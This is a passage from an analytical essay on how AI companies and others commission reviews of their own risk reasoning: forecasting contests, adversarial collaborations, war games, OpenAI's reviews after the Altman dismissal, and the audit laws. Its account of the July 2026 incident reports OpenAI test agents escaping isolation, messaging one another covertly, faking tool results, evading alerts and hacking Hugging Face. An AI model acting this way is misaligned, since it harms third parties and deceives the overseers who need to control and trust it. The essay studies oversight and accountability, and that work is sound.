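so the entrant needed evidence 2.3 times as likely to appear if humanity keeps control of AGI as if it doesn't. That is not a demanding standard for a medical test. It is demanding for an essay, because an essay seldom contains new data and mostly asks readers to reconsider things they could already have considered.

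The fund would judge the entries itself. Beckstead accepted that people who had spent tens of millions of dollars on AI safety might be unwilling to admit a mistake, so he planned for a separate panel of superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting shorter-term events, to look for entries that deserved a prize but had not received one.

The prizes covered only the fund's probabilities. One reader pointed out that nobody could win by proving that the fund was working on the wrong aspects of AI risk or that another cause was more important. The fund replied that it had started with something it could judge relatively cleanly. Another reader worried that the fund had not explained its reasons fully enough for anyone to attack them, and that it might then treat the lack of a winner as proof that it was right. The fund collapsed before the deadline, so this worry was never tested.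 Beckstead wrote that the prizes would probably never be paid.

### Open Philanthropy judges its own critics

Open Philanthropy (2023) took over the idea with $225,000 in prizes and two similar questions. An anonymous panel of its employees would judge the essays, and two-thirds of the score would depend on how much an essay changed a judge's beliefs. At the start, the judges' estimates ranged from 10 to 45% for the chance of AGI by 2043, and from 5 to 50% for the chance of catastrophe if AGI arrived by 2070.

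There was no superforecaster panel this time. The philosopher David Thorstad asked for a broader set of judges, saying that a foundation would normally put only one or two of its own people on such a panel and fill the rest with outside experts. The organiser answered that the contest was meant to change Open Philanthropy's thinking, and that an outsider could not easily represent its point of view. He was right, since only the judges could say whether they had changed their minds. But an essay may fail to persuade the judges either because it is wrong or because they share a blind spot. Outside judges could have helped to tell which, even if Open Philanthropy had kept the final decision.

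The contest attracted 135 essays. Schukraft (2023) named six winners in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*. Quintin Pope won $50,000 for arguing that human evolution gives no evidence that an AI's abilities will suddenly improve faster than its behaviour. David Wheaton won $37,500 for arguing that AI systems are very unlikely to deceive their trainers by default. Schukraft said in the discussion that the winners were, unsurprisingly, more sceptical about AI risk than Open Philanthropy was, and that the entries had not changed the judges' views "a ton".

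The judges did not say which arguments they had found convincing, and warned that they disagreed with some of the conclusions. Mowshowitz objected that this left readers unable to tell what to do with the results. He was particularly puzzled by the other $50,000 winner, in which Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow argued from interest rates. If investors expected AI to soon make everyone rich or kill them, people would have less reason to save, so borrowers would have to offer higher rates. Rates were not high, so the three concluded that either markets were wrong or transformative AI was not close. Mowshowitz thought investors were just not paying attention. Another reader, Matthew Barnett, disputed the claim that people would save less. He argued that investors who expected AI might save more to buy a share of the proceeds, which would push rates down.

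Readers also questioned the prize-winning paper by Alex Bates, which combined many forecasters' estimates of AI risk. The method of averaging made a large difference. If three people put a risk at 1, 10 and 50%, the ordinary average is about 20%, but averaging their odds geometrically, as Bates did, gives about 9%. Jaime Sevilla defended this method but thought the bigger problem was that Bates treated the forecasts for each stage on the way to catastrophe as independent. Public commenters may have tested the winning essays better than the judges did, since the commenters had to give their reasons.

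Open Philanthropy gave a separate $75,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute for a 2022 forecasting tournament, which it called the best recent challenge to its views on AI. It had not funded the tournament, but it had since recommended $6.3 million in grants to the institute. The essay contest led to no publicly known change in Open Philanthropy's grants. That may be because the six winning essays were weak or because the judges were stubborn, and the published results don't show which.

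### Eight weeks of argument

The organiser had told Thorstad that Open Philanthropy was also helping with an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (2024) describes the project, for which the institute recruited eleven people worried about AI and eleven sceptics in spring 2023. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, and the other two were experts on relevant subjects. All the worried participants were experts, referred by Open Philanthropy's staff and by other people in effective altruism. Open Philanthropy also paid for the study.

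For eight weeks the participants read background material, made forecasts, and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median worried participant spent 31. They looked for cruxes, meaning questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds about the danger.

The sceptics and the worried participants barely converged. At the start, the median sceptic put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 0.10%, and the median worried participant put it at 25%. By the end the figures were 0.12% and 20%, which still differed by a factor of about 200 in odds. Many participants said that the arguments were not what had moved them.

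Misunderstanding does not seem to explain the disagreement, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well. The sceptics gave a 90% chance that AI would exceed human performance on nearly all economically relevant thinking tasks by 2100, and the worried group gave 88%. But the worried group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics expected this in 2450. They also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. Their forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer, with the worried group putting the chance of some very bad outcome from AI at 40% and the sceptics at 30%.

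One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown, in an AI system by 2030. The researchers expected a crux of this quality to close only about 5% of the gap. Invented numbers help to explain why. Suppose the worried group gives such a discovery a 50% chance, and would then put the risk at 24%, or at 16% if nothing turned up. The sceptics give it a 10% chance, and would move to 0.5% or to just under 0.08%. A discovery would widen the gap from about 20 to 23.5 percentage points, because the worried group would move further. Only a negative result would narrow it, to about 16. If the true chance of a discovery is halfway between the two groups' estimates, the expected gap is

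0.3 × 23.5 + 0.7 × 15.9 ≈ 18.2 percentage points.

So even a question that matters to both groups would close less than a tenth of the gap on average.

One reader argued that if an argument fails to persuade smart people with good forecasting records, it is probably a bad argument. This is partly right, but superforecasters earned those records on questions that resolved within a few years, and the worried group knew the subject better. The institute had also deliberately picked people who disagreed strongly, and the worried ones came through the funder's network, so neither median shows what experts in general believe. Unlike readers of the first news stories about Team B, readers of this study could at least see how the researchers had chosen each side.

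The lack of agreement is not unusual. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations. Only about 34% reported that somebody had changed their beliefs, while 41% said that it was complicated. The institute's study, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025), appeared in the journal *Risk Analysis*. It tested beliefs about risk and did not ask participants to evaluate any company's or government's plan.

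### War games about AI

Players of Intelligence Rising act as governments, such as those of the United States and China, and as AI companies racing to build more powerful systems. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws on the experience of people who ran 43 games over four years. It concludes that races are destabilising and that avoiding catastrophe depends heavily on international cooperation.

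These conclusions may be right, but the game is weak evidence for them because the designers had already decided that the players were in a race, and the people who ran the games also supplied the observations. The game is better evidence of how players behave. If officials who arrive determined to cooperate keep abandoning their agreements in the third hour, the designers can learn from that because they did not write it into the rules.

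The AI Futures Project, a small research group best known for a scenario called *AI 2027*, runs its own tabletop exercise. A player in two versions reported opposite results. In the first, an unusually competent American government led an international agreement to pause AI development, and the humans won easily. In the second, China had the competent and worried government, but it had less leverage over the companies and countries leading the race, and the AIs won easily. Two games are weak evidence, but they suggest that the starting assumptions can determine the outcome before play begins.

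The AI's goals show this even more clearly. In the exercise, the player representing the AI draws its goals at random from a set that includes good, bad and mixed ones. Suppose an AI with bad goals takes over in 80% of its games and other AIs never do. Then 48% of games will end in a takeover if the designers put bad goals in 60% of draws, but only 16% will if they put them in 20%. The number of takeovers therefore mostly reflects what the designers believed. Comparing games with the same goals and different government policies would be more informative.

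A referee also has to decide on the spot whether an unexpected strategy works. One participant complained that he could not trust the exercise to respond accurately to creative ideas because the game master had so little time. The controllers of Millennium Challenge overruled Red to keep to their timetable, but even a well-meaning referee can protect a plan by judging a surprising move unrealistic.

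In September 2025 leaders of the animal welfare movement played an adapted version of the exercise, in which some represented farming companies or animal advocates. According to *AGI × Animals Wargame*, the organisers chose people for their potential influence on the movement's strategy, so what they learned could affect real decisions.

The AI Futures Project also uses written scenarios. *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* (2025) announced that the group's next big project would be a scenario showing how the American government should act as AI rapidly improves, with recommended policies. It argued that many proposals fail when someone tries to write a plausible story in which they help. Doing so forces an author to say who does what, and when. But the author also decides how China, the companies and the AIs respond, and can easily give them convenient reactions, though a rival could write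 those parts instead.

### Critics nobody asked

*AI 2027*, the project's own forecast, was published in April 2025 with Scott Alexander among its authors. It described superhuman AI arriving within a few years. In June a blogger who writes as titotal published a long critique of the statistical model behind the forecast's dates, after reading the model's code as well as the explanation of it.

His main target was a curve for the length of the tasks AI can complete. In one version of the model, each doubling of this length takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes five months, all the later ones together, however many there are, are finished after

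5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 5 / (1 − 0.9) = 50 months.

At that point the model's AI can complete tasks of infinite length. The starting point also makes little difference. With these numbers, AI takes about 33 months to become able to do tasks a thousand times as long as it can now. If it could now do only tasks a thousandth as long, it would reach the same level about 11 months later, whereas with steady doubling the delay would be 50 months. The forecasters expected acceleration because an AI able to do year-long tasks may need few new skills to do two-year ones. But titotal objected that they had little evidence for this particular curve, and that it fitted the past badly. He also found that a graph they had used to publicise the forecast did not show the model's actual output.

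Eli Lifland, one of the model's authors, replied publicly, accepted some of the criticisms and revised the model. In December 2025 the project published a new model, which put the full automation of coding about three years later than the old one. The authors attributed most of the change to expecting AI to speed up AI research less before that point, so titotal does not deserve credit for all of it. He showed that the model gave weak support for its dates, not that AI progress would be slow. Still, his critique led to a clearer revision than the $225,000 contest did. He could inspect the code, and his objections were specific enough for the authors to check.

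*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, was harder to test. The paper, published in March 2025, proposed that countries deter one another from racing to build superintelligence by threatening to sabotage any project that might give one country dominance. It called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Iskander Rehman and two colleagues at RAND replied that the nuclear doctrine discourages attacks, whereas this one depends on being ready to attack first. Other critics doubted that a government could tell how close a rival was to superintelligence, or that sabotage would delay the rival for long.

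Hendrycks and Adam Khoja answered that deterrence was still the best option available. If a rival had a 70% chance each of noticing a project in time, deciding to act and succeeding, the threat would work only about 34% of the time. The critics could call that a failure, while Hendrycks could say that a one-in-three chance of losing a hundred-billion-dollar project would make any government hesitate. The authors kept their proposal. Readers had no code to inspect and no past case for comparison, so they had to judge the exchange for themselves.

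### Reviewing Anthropic's safeguards

AI companies have begun to let outsiders review some of their reasoning about risk. In 2025 Anthropic wrote a report on whether its deployed models might sabotage its work or help cause a catastrophe by pursuing goals of their own. The company concluded that the risk was very low, though not negligible. METR reviewed the report and published its opinion, agreeing with that conclusion but not with every argument for it. This was a real outside check, since METR could have disagreed in public. But Anthropic had chosen the question, which covered the danger from models it had already built and not whether it should build more powerful ones.

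A finding about safeguards used to bear on that decision too, because Anthropic had pledged in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if it could not make its models adequately safe. A reviewer who found the safeguards inadequate would in effect have been telling the company to pause. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped the pledge. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

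Under the new policy, Anthropic promised regular risk reports and, in some circumstances, outside reviewers with access to nearly all of the text. Readers may learn more about the safeguards, but a bad review no longer commits the company to anything as drastic as stopping. Anthropic's defenders can reply that a promise to stop alone was never very credible, and that stopping might just leave the lead to a less careful company. That may be true, but the rest of Anthropic's strategy depends on this assumption, and reviewers of its safeguards take it for granted. To test it, a reviewer would need to ask how rivals would respond to a pause, how large Anthropic's lead was, and whether its own progress was making the others go faster.

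## 2023–2026: reviews commissioned after crises at AI companies

When a company gets into trouble, its directors often hire outsiders to investigate. The investigators may find out what happened. The directors can also put off awkward questions until the review is finished, then attach a respected name to whatever they decide. A single review can do all of this, whatever the directors intended.

The published record often shows whether a company used a review mainly to find facts, to delay action or to benefit from the reviewers' reputation. A review that found facts will have reported some that outsiders didn't know and that the company would rather have kept quiet. The purpose was more likely delay if the company carried on as before during the review and changed little afterwards. If the company cites the reviewers in support of a conclusion broader than the question it let them answer,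 it probably wanted their reputation. OpenAI has commissioned outside reviews of two crises, the dismissal of Sam Altman in November 2023 and an attack by its own AI agents on another company in July 2026.

### WilmerHale and the dismissal of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Most of the staff threatened to leave. *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* (Gerut, 2024) describes four chaotic days that ended with Altman back in his job. Most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board.

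The new board assigned two members, chairman Bret Taylor and economist Larry Summers, to oversee a review. They interviewed several law firms and chose two lawyers from WilmerHale, according to a December update from OpenAI (2023). Neither Taylor nor Summers had taken part in Altman's dismissal, so they were not judging their own decision. But they had joined the board under the settlement that brought him back. If the lawyers had concluded that he should go, the settlement would have collapsed and the staff might have threatened to leave again.

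WilmerHale's lawyers seem to have worked hard. When OpenAI announced the result in March 2024, it said they had conducted dozens of interviews with former directors, executives, advisers and other witnesses, and had reviewed more than 30,000 documents. By comparison, Enron's lawyers had interviewed ten people. But OpenAI published only a summary, so the public could not see what the lawyers had asked or what the witnesses had told them.

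According to Best of AI's *Review completed, Altman, Brockman to continue to lead OpenAI*, the summary's two main findings were that the old board had acted within its discretion and that Altman's conduct did not mandate his removal. Both would be true of almost any dismissed chief executive, because a board may usually dismiss one it no longer trusts, and only serious misconduct would oblige it to. Neither finding establishes whether dismissing Altman had been wise, and the new directors answered that question themselves.

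According to Gerut, the lawyers concluded that the old board had not realised that dismissing Altman would "destabilize" the company, and had not given him a chance to respond to its concerns. Taylor told reporters that the review found the directors had acted in good faith. He called the cause of the dismissal "simply a breakdown in trust" and said it had nothing to do with product safety, the company's finances or its statements to customers, according to OODAloop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024).

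The summary leaves out the most important part of the explanation, which is whether trust broke down because Altman misled the directors or because they were too suspicious of him. Its remark about product safety concerned the directors' reasons for dismissing him, but a hurried reader could take it as a favourable verdict on OpenAI's safety work.

With the summary, the board announced its "full confidence" in Altman and in Greg Brockman, the company's president, and returned Altman to the board. The board made these decisions itself, but said it had based them on the record developed by the law firm WilmerHale. ABC News reported in its headline that Altman would stay on and rejoin the board "following external review" (Deliso 2024, *Sam Altman to remain as CEO of OpenAI, rejoin board*).

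Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two of the directors who had voted to dismiss Altman, complained in *The Economist* in May 2024 that OpenAI had given few specifics to justify the finding that his conduct did not require removal, and had not released the report even to employees. They also wrote that his behaviour had undermined the board's oversight of important decisions and internal safety procedures. Taylor and Summers rejected their claims in the same magazine, citing the WilmerHale review, the unpublished investigation that Toner and McCauley had complained about.

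Toner and McCauley were defending a decision that had gone badly for them, but readers can check for themselves that the summary gives few specifics. OpenAI had a fair reason to protect witnesses, who may speak more freely to lawyers if their words stay private. But it could have described Altman's disputed conduct without naming the people who complained.

OpenAI could have captured the review at several points, since it chose the lawyers, received their findings and decided what to publish. No one has shown that it removed an adverse finding. The review also came close to theatre, because Altman had been back at work for months by the time it ended. Evidence of fraud would presumably still have led the board to fire him, but evidence that he had been evasive with his directors, which was roughly what the old board had alleged, probably would not have.

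### OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its AI models could exploit security flaws, with some of the usual safeguards switched off. It ran the models as agents, which carry out long tasks with software tools, and intended to isolate them from one another and from the internet. Many of them found ways to communicate, got online and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They were trying to score well on the test. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI discovered its agents' role on 20 July.

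OpenAI promised a technical report, with outside advisers and oversight from its board's Safety and Security Committee (OpenAI, 2026). The report appeared on 26 August, the same day as an outside analysis by METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems that may be untrustworthy. OpenAI's report was 37 pages long and the outside analysis was 91, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

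OpenAI itself disclosed the most damaging facts about its staff. It reported that agents had begun leaving one another messages in May, during training, and that around 26 May an internal team noticed this and saw agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to a cybersecurity test, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July staff found that agents had gained administrator-level control of an internal service. They took the service offline and closed the weaknesses they knew about. Testing resumed on 7 July, and the events that led to the attack began the next day.

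Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) took its headline from these missed chances. OpenAI's account of them is probably accurate, since the company had more to gain from hiding them than from admitting them. But it wrote only that, with hindsight, early signals could have triggered an earlier response, and it left its handling of such alerts to a separate, unfinished review. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, complained that OpenAI's report quoted almost no reasoning by the models or by employees.

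The employees' reasoning matters most for 27 June, when they received a sound warning and the test went on. This looks like neglect, but they may have had a decent excuse, because a test of hacking ability can be expected to produce strange network traffic. A reader can't judge the excuse without knowing what the alert said and who decided it was harmless.

### Six days inside the company

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood jointly wrote the outside analysis, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). In it, they answered seven questions that they had agreed with OpenAI on 29 July. OpenAI first offered them two days on its premises, then invited them back twice, for six days in all. They took no payment, but for the analysis they accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which they valued at about $400,000.

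They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. According to the web version by Wijk and colleagues, over 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board as the attack accelerated quickly took part, although they recognised that it was outside their task and unethical. At least 96 transcripts, which record what each agent thought and did, contained tool results that agents had faked. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reported that the incident was much larger than people had believed.

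The reviewers nearly had to work from a poor sample. By the end of their first visit they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. To check how much was missing, they took random messages from the agents' shared board and tried to find who had written them. Of 15 messages about the attack, they could trace three. If the transcripts had covered half of the relevant activity, the chance of tracing three or fewer would have been

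(1 + 15 + 105 + 455) / 2¹⁵ ≈ 1.8%.

This looked like strong evidence that the set covered less than half of the activity, until OpenAI searched more carefully and traced six of the 15 messages. If the set had covered half the activity, six or fewer would be traceable about 30% of the time. OpenAI then repeated the check with about 300 messages and traced only 25% of them. After allowing for authors its search had missed, it estimated that the set covered roughly 30% of the activity. OpenAI had now shown that its own selection was inadequate more convincingly than the reviewers had, and it gathered a much fuller set of 1,196 transcripts for their third visit.

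A company trying to control the evidence would not have done this, since it could have disputed the sample of 15 and stopped there. The episode also shows what the reviewers would have missed if OpenAI had held them to the original two days.

More time would also have eased another problem. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes), so the reviewers gave much of the reading to AI agents. They relied mainly on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, though Greenblatt (2026) put its share of the activity at only about 5%. The reviewers warned that these agents had much worse judgement than human researchers, and said they would have struggled to tell if GPT-5.6 was misleading them.

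Greenblatt called the exercise a "slop-vestigation", according to *How good are slop-vestigators*, which tested how well AI agents can do such work. The best models covered up to 51% of the findings in its marking scheme. OpenAI's models were less likely than others to suggest that the agents under investigation came from inside an AI company. They were also less likely to do so when the researchers altered the data to point to Anthropic, so they do not seem to have been biased in favour of OpenAI in particular. But reviewers who rely on one company's models will share those models' blind spots.

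The reviewers could not use the model responsible for most of the activity. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model, and that its own researchers could not use it either. This is a sensible precaution with a dangerous model, but it prevented the reviewers from rerunning the test under different conditions to see what changed the agents' behaviour.

### What OpenAI could remove or exclude

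OpenAI agreed at the start that the reviewers could publish the general scope and terms of their work, but it could redact any other nonpublic information. The reviewers' private report to the company quoted the agents' reasoning more than 100 times. OpenAI limited the public version to 30 verbatim quotations, citing intellectual property. The reviewers paraphrased some of the others and marked the paraphrases.

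They also stated on the first page that, except where noted, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions. This lets readers know whether a redaction mattered without revealing what was removed. Such a statement is useful only if the reviewers would be willing to publish a less flattering one, and they might have hesitated because they depend on AI companies' goodwill. In a footnote, they acknowledged worrying that a harsh report could discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again, and said this had affected judgement calls in the drafting and redaction. They also changed some of the emphasis and tone after comments from OpenAI, but stood by their substantive conclusions.

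Few reviewers admit this much, and the admission deserves to be taken seriously. A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, the LessWrong post about the report, argued that no other industry would call such a review independent. He praised the reviewers but objected to the terms of the review. His objection applies most to the report's tone, because the numbers are harder to soften. A reviewer who wanted to spare OpenAI is also unlikely to have led with 700 attackers.

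The exclusions did more to limit the report than the redactions. OpenAI set the dates from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the data came from 7 July or later. This left out the first messages in May and the agents' break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure on 19 July. Under the agreement the reviewers also could not assess:

- whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances
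- how training had produced the behaviour
- how well OpenAI's safeguards, its investigation and its planned remedies worked

METR had recently proposed that investigations of this kind should examine the motives behind an AI system's misconduct and how training had produced them (The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*). OpenAI accepted an inquiry into the agents' reasoning but not into how training had produced it. It added a question about whether the nature of the test had contributed. That was worth asking, since many of the test's tasks were impossible to complete as intended, and agents with impossible tasks had the most reason to cheat. But it directed attention to the test rather than to how OpenAI had trained the model.

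This was an unusually well-documented case of partial capture. OpenAI controlled the dates, questions, data and redactions of its own review, and it excluded its own conduct, among other subjects. There is little sign of advocacy, because OpenAI had no obvious wish to hear that so many of its agents had joined in. The work was also not just for show. OpenAI said the outside assessment had informed its own analysis, and the reviewers had been sending it drafts since the beginning of August. However, the reviewers did not see OpenAI's report before publication, so they could not object to its account or its plan.

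OpenAI also promised to restrict network access, alert staff within 30 minutes of a problem and automatically pause work if nobody resolved it (CyberScoop). The pause would help when an alert goes unread. But on 27 June people read the alert and decided that the test could continue, so a pause might not have helped unless the new rules stop staff from marking such an alert as resolved. Nobody had asked METR or Redwood whether the plan would work.

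### The case for fast, limited access

OpenAI can argue that the realistic alternative was no outside review. Its engineers were still working out what had happened when the reviewers arrived. On 3 August the reviewers proposed a wider set of data, and OpenAI replied that reconstructing it would take substantial extra time. The reviewers had already said they were happy to proceed without it if they could describe the gaps. The joint report came out four weeks after the agreement, soon enough for other companies to use its lessons in their own tests. A full inquiry into everything since May might have taken many months.

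The reviewers called the exercise "an excellent precedent". They have an interest in being invited back, but the LessWrong editor who featured their post also thought it much better than a company report alone. That seems right, because without the reviewers the public would have had a dry chronology and almost none of the agents' reasoning, which is the best evidence of why the agents attacked.

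Speed explains why the reviewers began with two days and an incomplete set of transcripts, but not why they could not examine the decision of 27 June. Conducting a few interviews and reading the messages staff exchanged that day would have taken far less time than reviewing 1,300 transcripts, and need not have revealed how OpenAI trains its models.

METR and Redwood could publish their findings but could not examine OpenAI's decisions. OpenAI could defend this limit by saying that they specialise in the behaviour of AI systems, and that it had a security firm, CrowdStrike, to validate its other findings. But by OpenAI's own description, it retained CrowdStrike to assist its lawyers. Experts in that position normally report to the lawyers, and legal privilege may keep their work private. CrowdStrike therefore had no evident right to publish, even if it could examine OpenAI's decisions.

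Whether a limited review is better than none also depends on how readers understand its label. The *Washington Examiner* called the joint report "an independent review", and someone who reads only that may think outsiders have checked OpenAI's handling of the whole incident. A limited review is useful to people who know its limits, but it can lead others to think the company's conduct was examined more thoroughly than it was.

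### The pledges of September 2026

Two weeks after the reports, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that AI companies embed outside evaluators, and committed Anthropic to doing so without waiting for its rivals. Altman pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment, according to the news agency ANI.

METR and Redwood were limited most by having to reconstruct events from transcripts a month later. Outside evaluators already embedded at OpenAI in June could have asked about the alert while the test was running. But they would need access to such alerts and the right to object publicly. If the company could still redact their findings, as OpenAI could in August, they might learn more than visiting evaluators without publishing more. Working with the same colleagues every day might also lead them to think like those colleagues,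 as the Defense Science Board warned.

Amodei made his pledge while arguing that the industry should coordinate the pace of its progress. If Anthropic chose evaluators because they agreed with him, a rival could fairly call their findings advocacy.

On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed a White House accord on advanced AI. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, though Trump called it morally binding, according to NDTV Profit.

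OpenAI's board already had a safety committee when staff let the June test continue, so a committee is clearly not enough. An auditor might help, depending on what he audits. If OpenAI's procedures left the decision to whoever was on call, an auditor who checked only that the company followed them could have passed it in June without asking whether on-call staff should make that decision.

The September announcements state intentions and don't show whether evaluators had started work or auditors had received access by December 2026. The evaluators' names, starting dates and published terms would be better evidence, but they would show only that a company had given someone access. If the company then ignored what its evaluators or auditors told it, the failure would be neglect, and outsiders would learn of it only if the reviewers were free to publish.

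## Rules that protect a review, applied to an AI company's plan

METR and Redwood worked at OpenAI on terms that OpenAI was free to refuse. Governments and scientific bodies have written rules that limit a sponsor's freedom to refuse such terms. The rules leave gaps, and a board that wanted an honest review of its strategy would have to close them in the review's charter.

### Balance and conflicts of interest

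The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 covers most outside groups that advise the US government. GSA's *Federal Advisory Committee Act* (2013) requires a committee's membership to be "fairly balanced in terms of the points of view represented" and bars the appointing authority from inappropriately influencing its advice. The Act exempts the CIA, and the exemption is still in the U.S. Code (2024). Without it, Bush would have struggled to reconcile these rules with a Team B selected for its sombre views.

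Elsewhere the duty is weaker than it sounds. The U.S. Code requires officials who create a committee to follow it only "to the extent" that it is applicable, and a report from the National Academies, which advise the government on science, points out that the Act never defines that extent. In the 1980s, public interest groups sued over the membership of a food safety committee and lost in the D.C. Circuit, in *Public Citizen v. National Advisory Committee on Microbiological Criteria for Foods*. One judge thought the courts could not decide such a claim at all, another agreed with the lower court that the challenge failed, and the third partly dissented.

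Officials also apply the duty unevenly. Brown (2008), in *Fairly Balanced*, found that officials judge members classed as experts by their professional competence and those classed as representatives by their political interests, so they can overlook an expert's opinions on the disputed question. In 2004 GAO, Congress's audit office, found that agencies were appointing some experts as "representatives" of their fields, which exempted them from the usual conflict-of-interest review.

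The Act can do little once a report is out, as a recent case shows. In 2025 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, picked five researchers who question mainstream climate science. An official told them that their "exact charge" was to update the science relevant to the "endangerment" finding, according to emails in the Environmental Defense Fund's *Court Rules Trump Administration’s Secret “Climate Working Group” Violated Federal Law* (2026). Much of US climate policy rests on this 2009 finding, which the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) wanted to repeal. The Fund was suing the Department of Energy and chose which emails to highlight, but the government had by then stopped contesting the claim that it had broken transparency law, according to E&E News' *Judge orders DOE to release records on climate working group*.

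The group met in secret at least 18 times. In January 2026, six months after the report appeared, a judge ruled that the department had violated the Act. By then the EPA had cited the report 22 times in its proposal. Under the Act, the department had to disclose how it had run the review, but it kept the report. It said it was pleased that the judge had refused to stop it from using the report or keeping it online (Los Angeles Times' *Trump administration’s climate skepticism effort violated federal law, judge rules* (2026)).

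The National Academies follow stricter rules, which Congress added in 1997. They must publish the names of proposed members for comment, and may appoint somebody with a conflict of interest only if the Academies judge the conflict unavoidable and disclose it. Their policy defines a conflict as an interest, usually financial, that could significantly impair a member's objectivity or give somebody an unfair competitive advantage. It doesn't count a strong opinion as a conflict, and the Academies balance strong opinions by appointing people who disagree. This distinction is sensible because it lets a committee include authentic dissenters. In AI, though, conflicts are so common that the Academies could call almost any of them unavoidable. Another weakness is that the agency paying for a study normally helps negotiate the question it will address.

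### Ministers and commanders

Under the UK's Inquiries Act 2005, a minister decides whether to hold an inquiry, appoints the chair and writes the terms of reference. The minister must consult the chair about the terms but does not need the chair's agreement. The minister can also amend the terms later if the public interest seems to require it, restrict what the inquiry publishes, or end it. Before the Act passed, Peter Cory, a retired Canadian judge who had investigated killings in Northern Ireland for the British and Irish governments, said he would advise Canadian judges to refuse to serve under it.

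The chair of one of these inquiries can compel people to produce evidence, which a company's reviewers cannot do. The government had appointed the chair of the Covid inquiry, but when the Cabinet Office went to court in 2023 to avoid giving the inquiry unredacted WhatsApp messages, it lost.

The Ministry of Defence's red-teaming handbook is guidance, mostly on techniques for questioning assumptions. It offers no such protection, since a commander who ignores a red team breaks no law. The handbook would help a sponsor who wants to hear criticism.

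### The new audit laws

In July 2026, Illinois governor JB Pritzker signed Senate Bill 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. From 2028, it will require companies that develop the most powerful AI models and have more than $500 million in revenue to hire an independent auditor every year. California's and New York's AI safety laws have no such requirement, though advocates sought one in both, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

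The developer chooses the auditor and pays the fee. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee must not depend on the results. But an auditor who wants to be rehired next year still has a reason to please the developer. If the contract is worth $2 million a year and a satisfied developer would keep the auditor for ten years, a harsh first report puts the remaining $18 million at risk.

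The law covers only compliance and doesn't require anyone to ask whether a company should be building its models. A developer must write and follow a "frontier AI framework", a document describing how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks, and the auditor reports whether it has substantially done so. A developer that finds its framework inconvenient can weaken it, publish a justification within 30 days, and pass the next audit. Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause in February 2026. If it did the same under this law, the auditor would then hold it to the new policy.

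Within those limits the audit could be useful. The auditor sees unredacted documents and must assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether senior staff have the power to enforce them. The audit might therefore cover a decision like the one OpenAI's on-call staff made in June 2026. The developer must publish the report within 30 days of receiving it, and must describe and justify any redactions it makes. The penalties are small. A first violation costs up to $1 million and later ones up to $3 million, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI With New Safety* (2026). Even $3 million is at most 0.6% of a year's revenue for the smallest company the audit rule covers.

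California's law regulates the auditors. Starting in 2029, anyone who audits an AI system's compliance with state law must join a public registry, according to the final text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Auditors may not examine their own work. A firm may not assign anyone who held a responsible job in the audited area during the previous 12 months. Individuals may not seek or accept a job with the company while they are auditing it, but they can accept one the day after they finish. Earlier drafts would have made them wait a year. The law's best provision requires auditors to list what they did not assess and any material gaps in their evidence. But the report goes to the company, and the law does not require the company to publish it.

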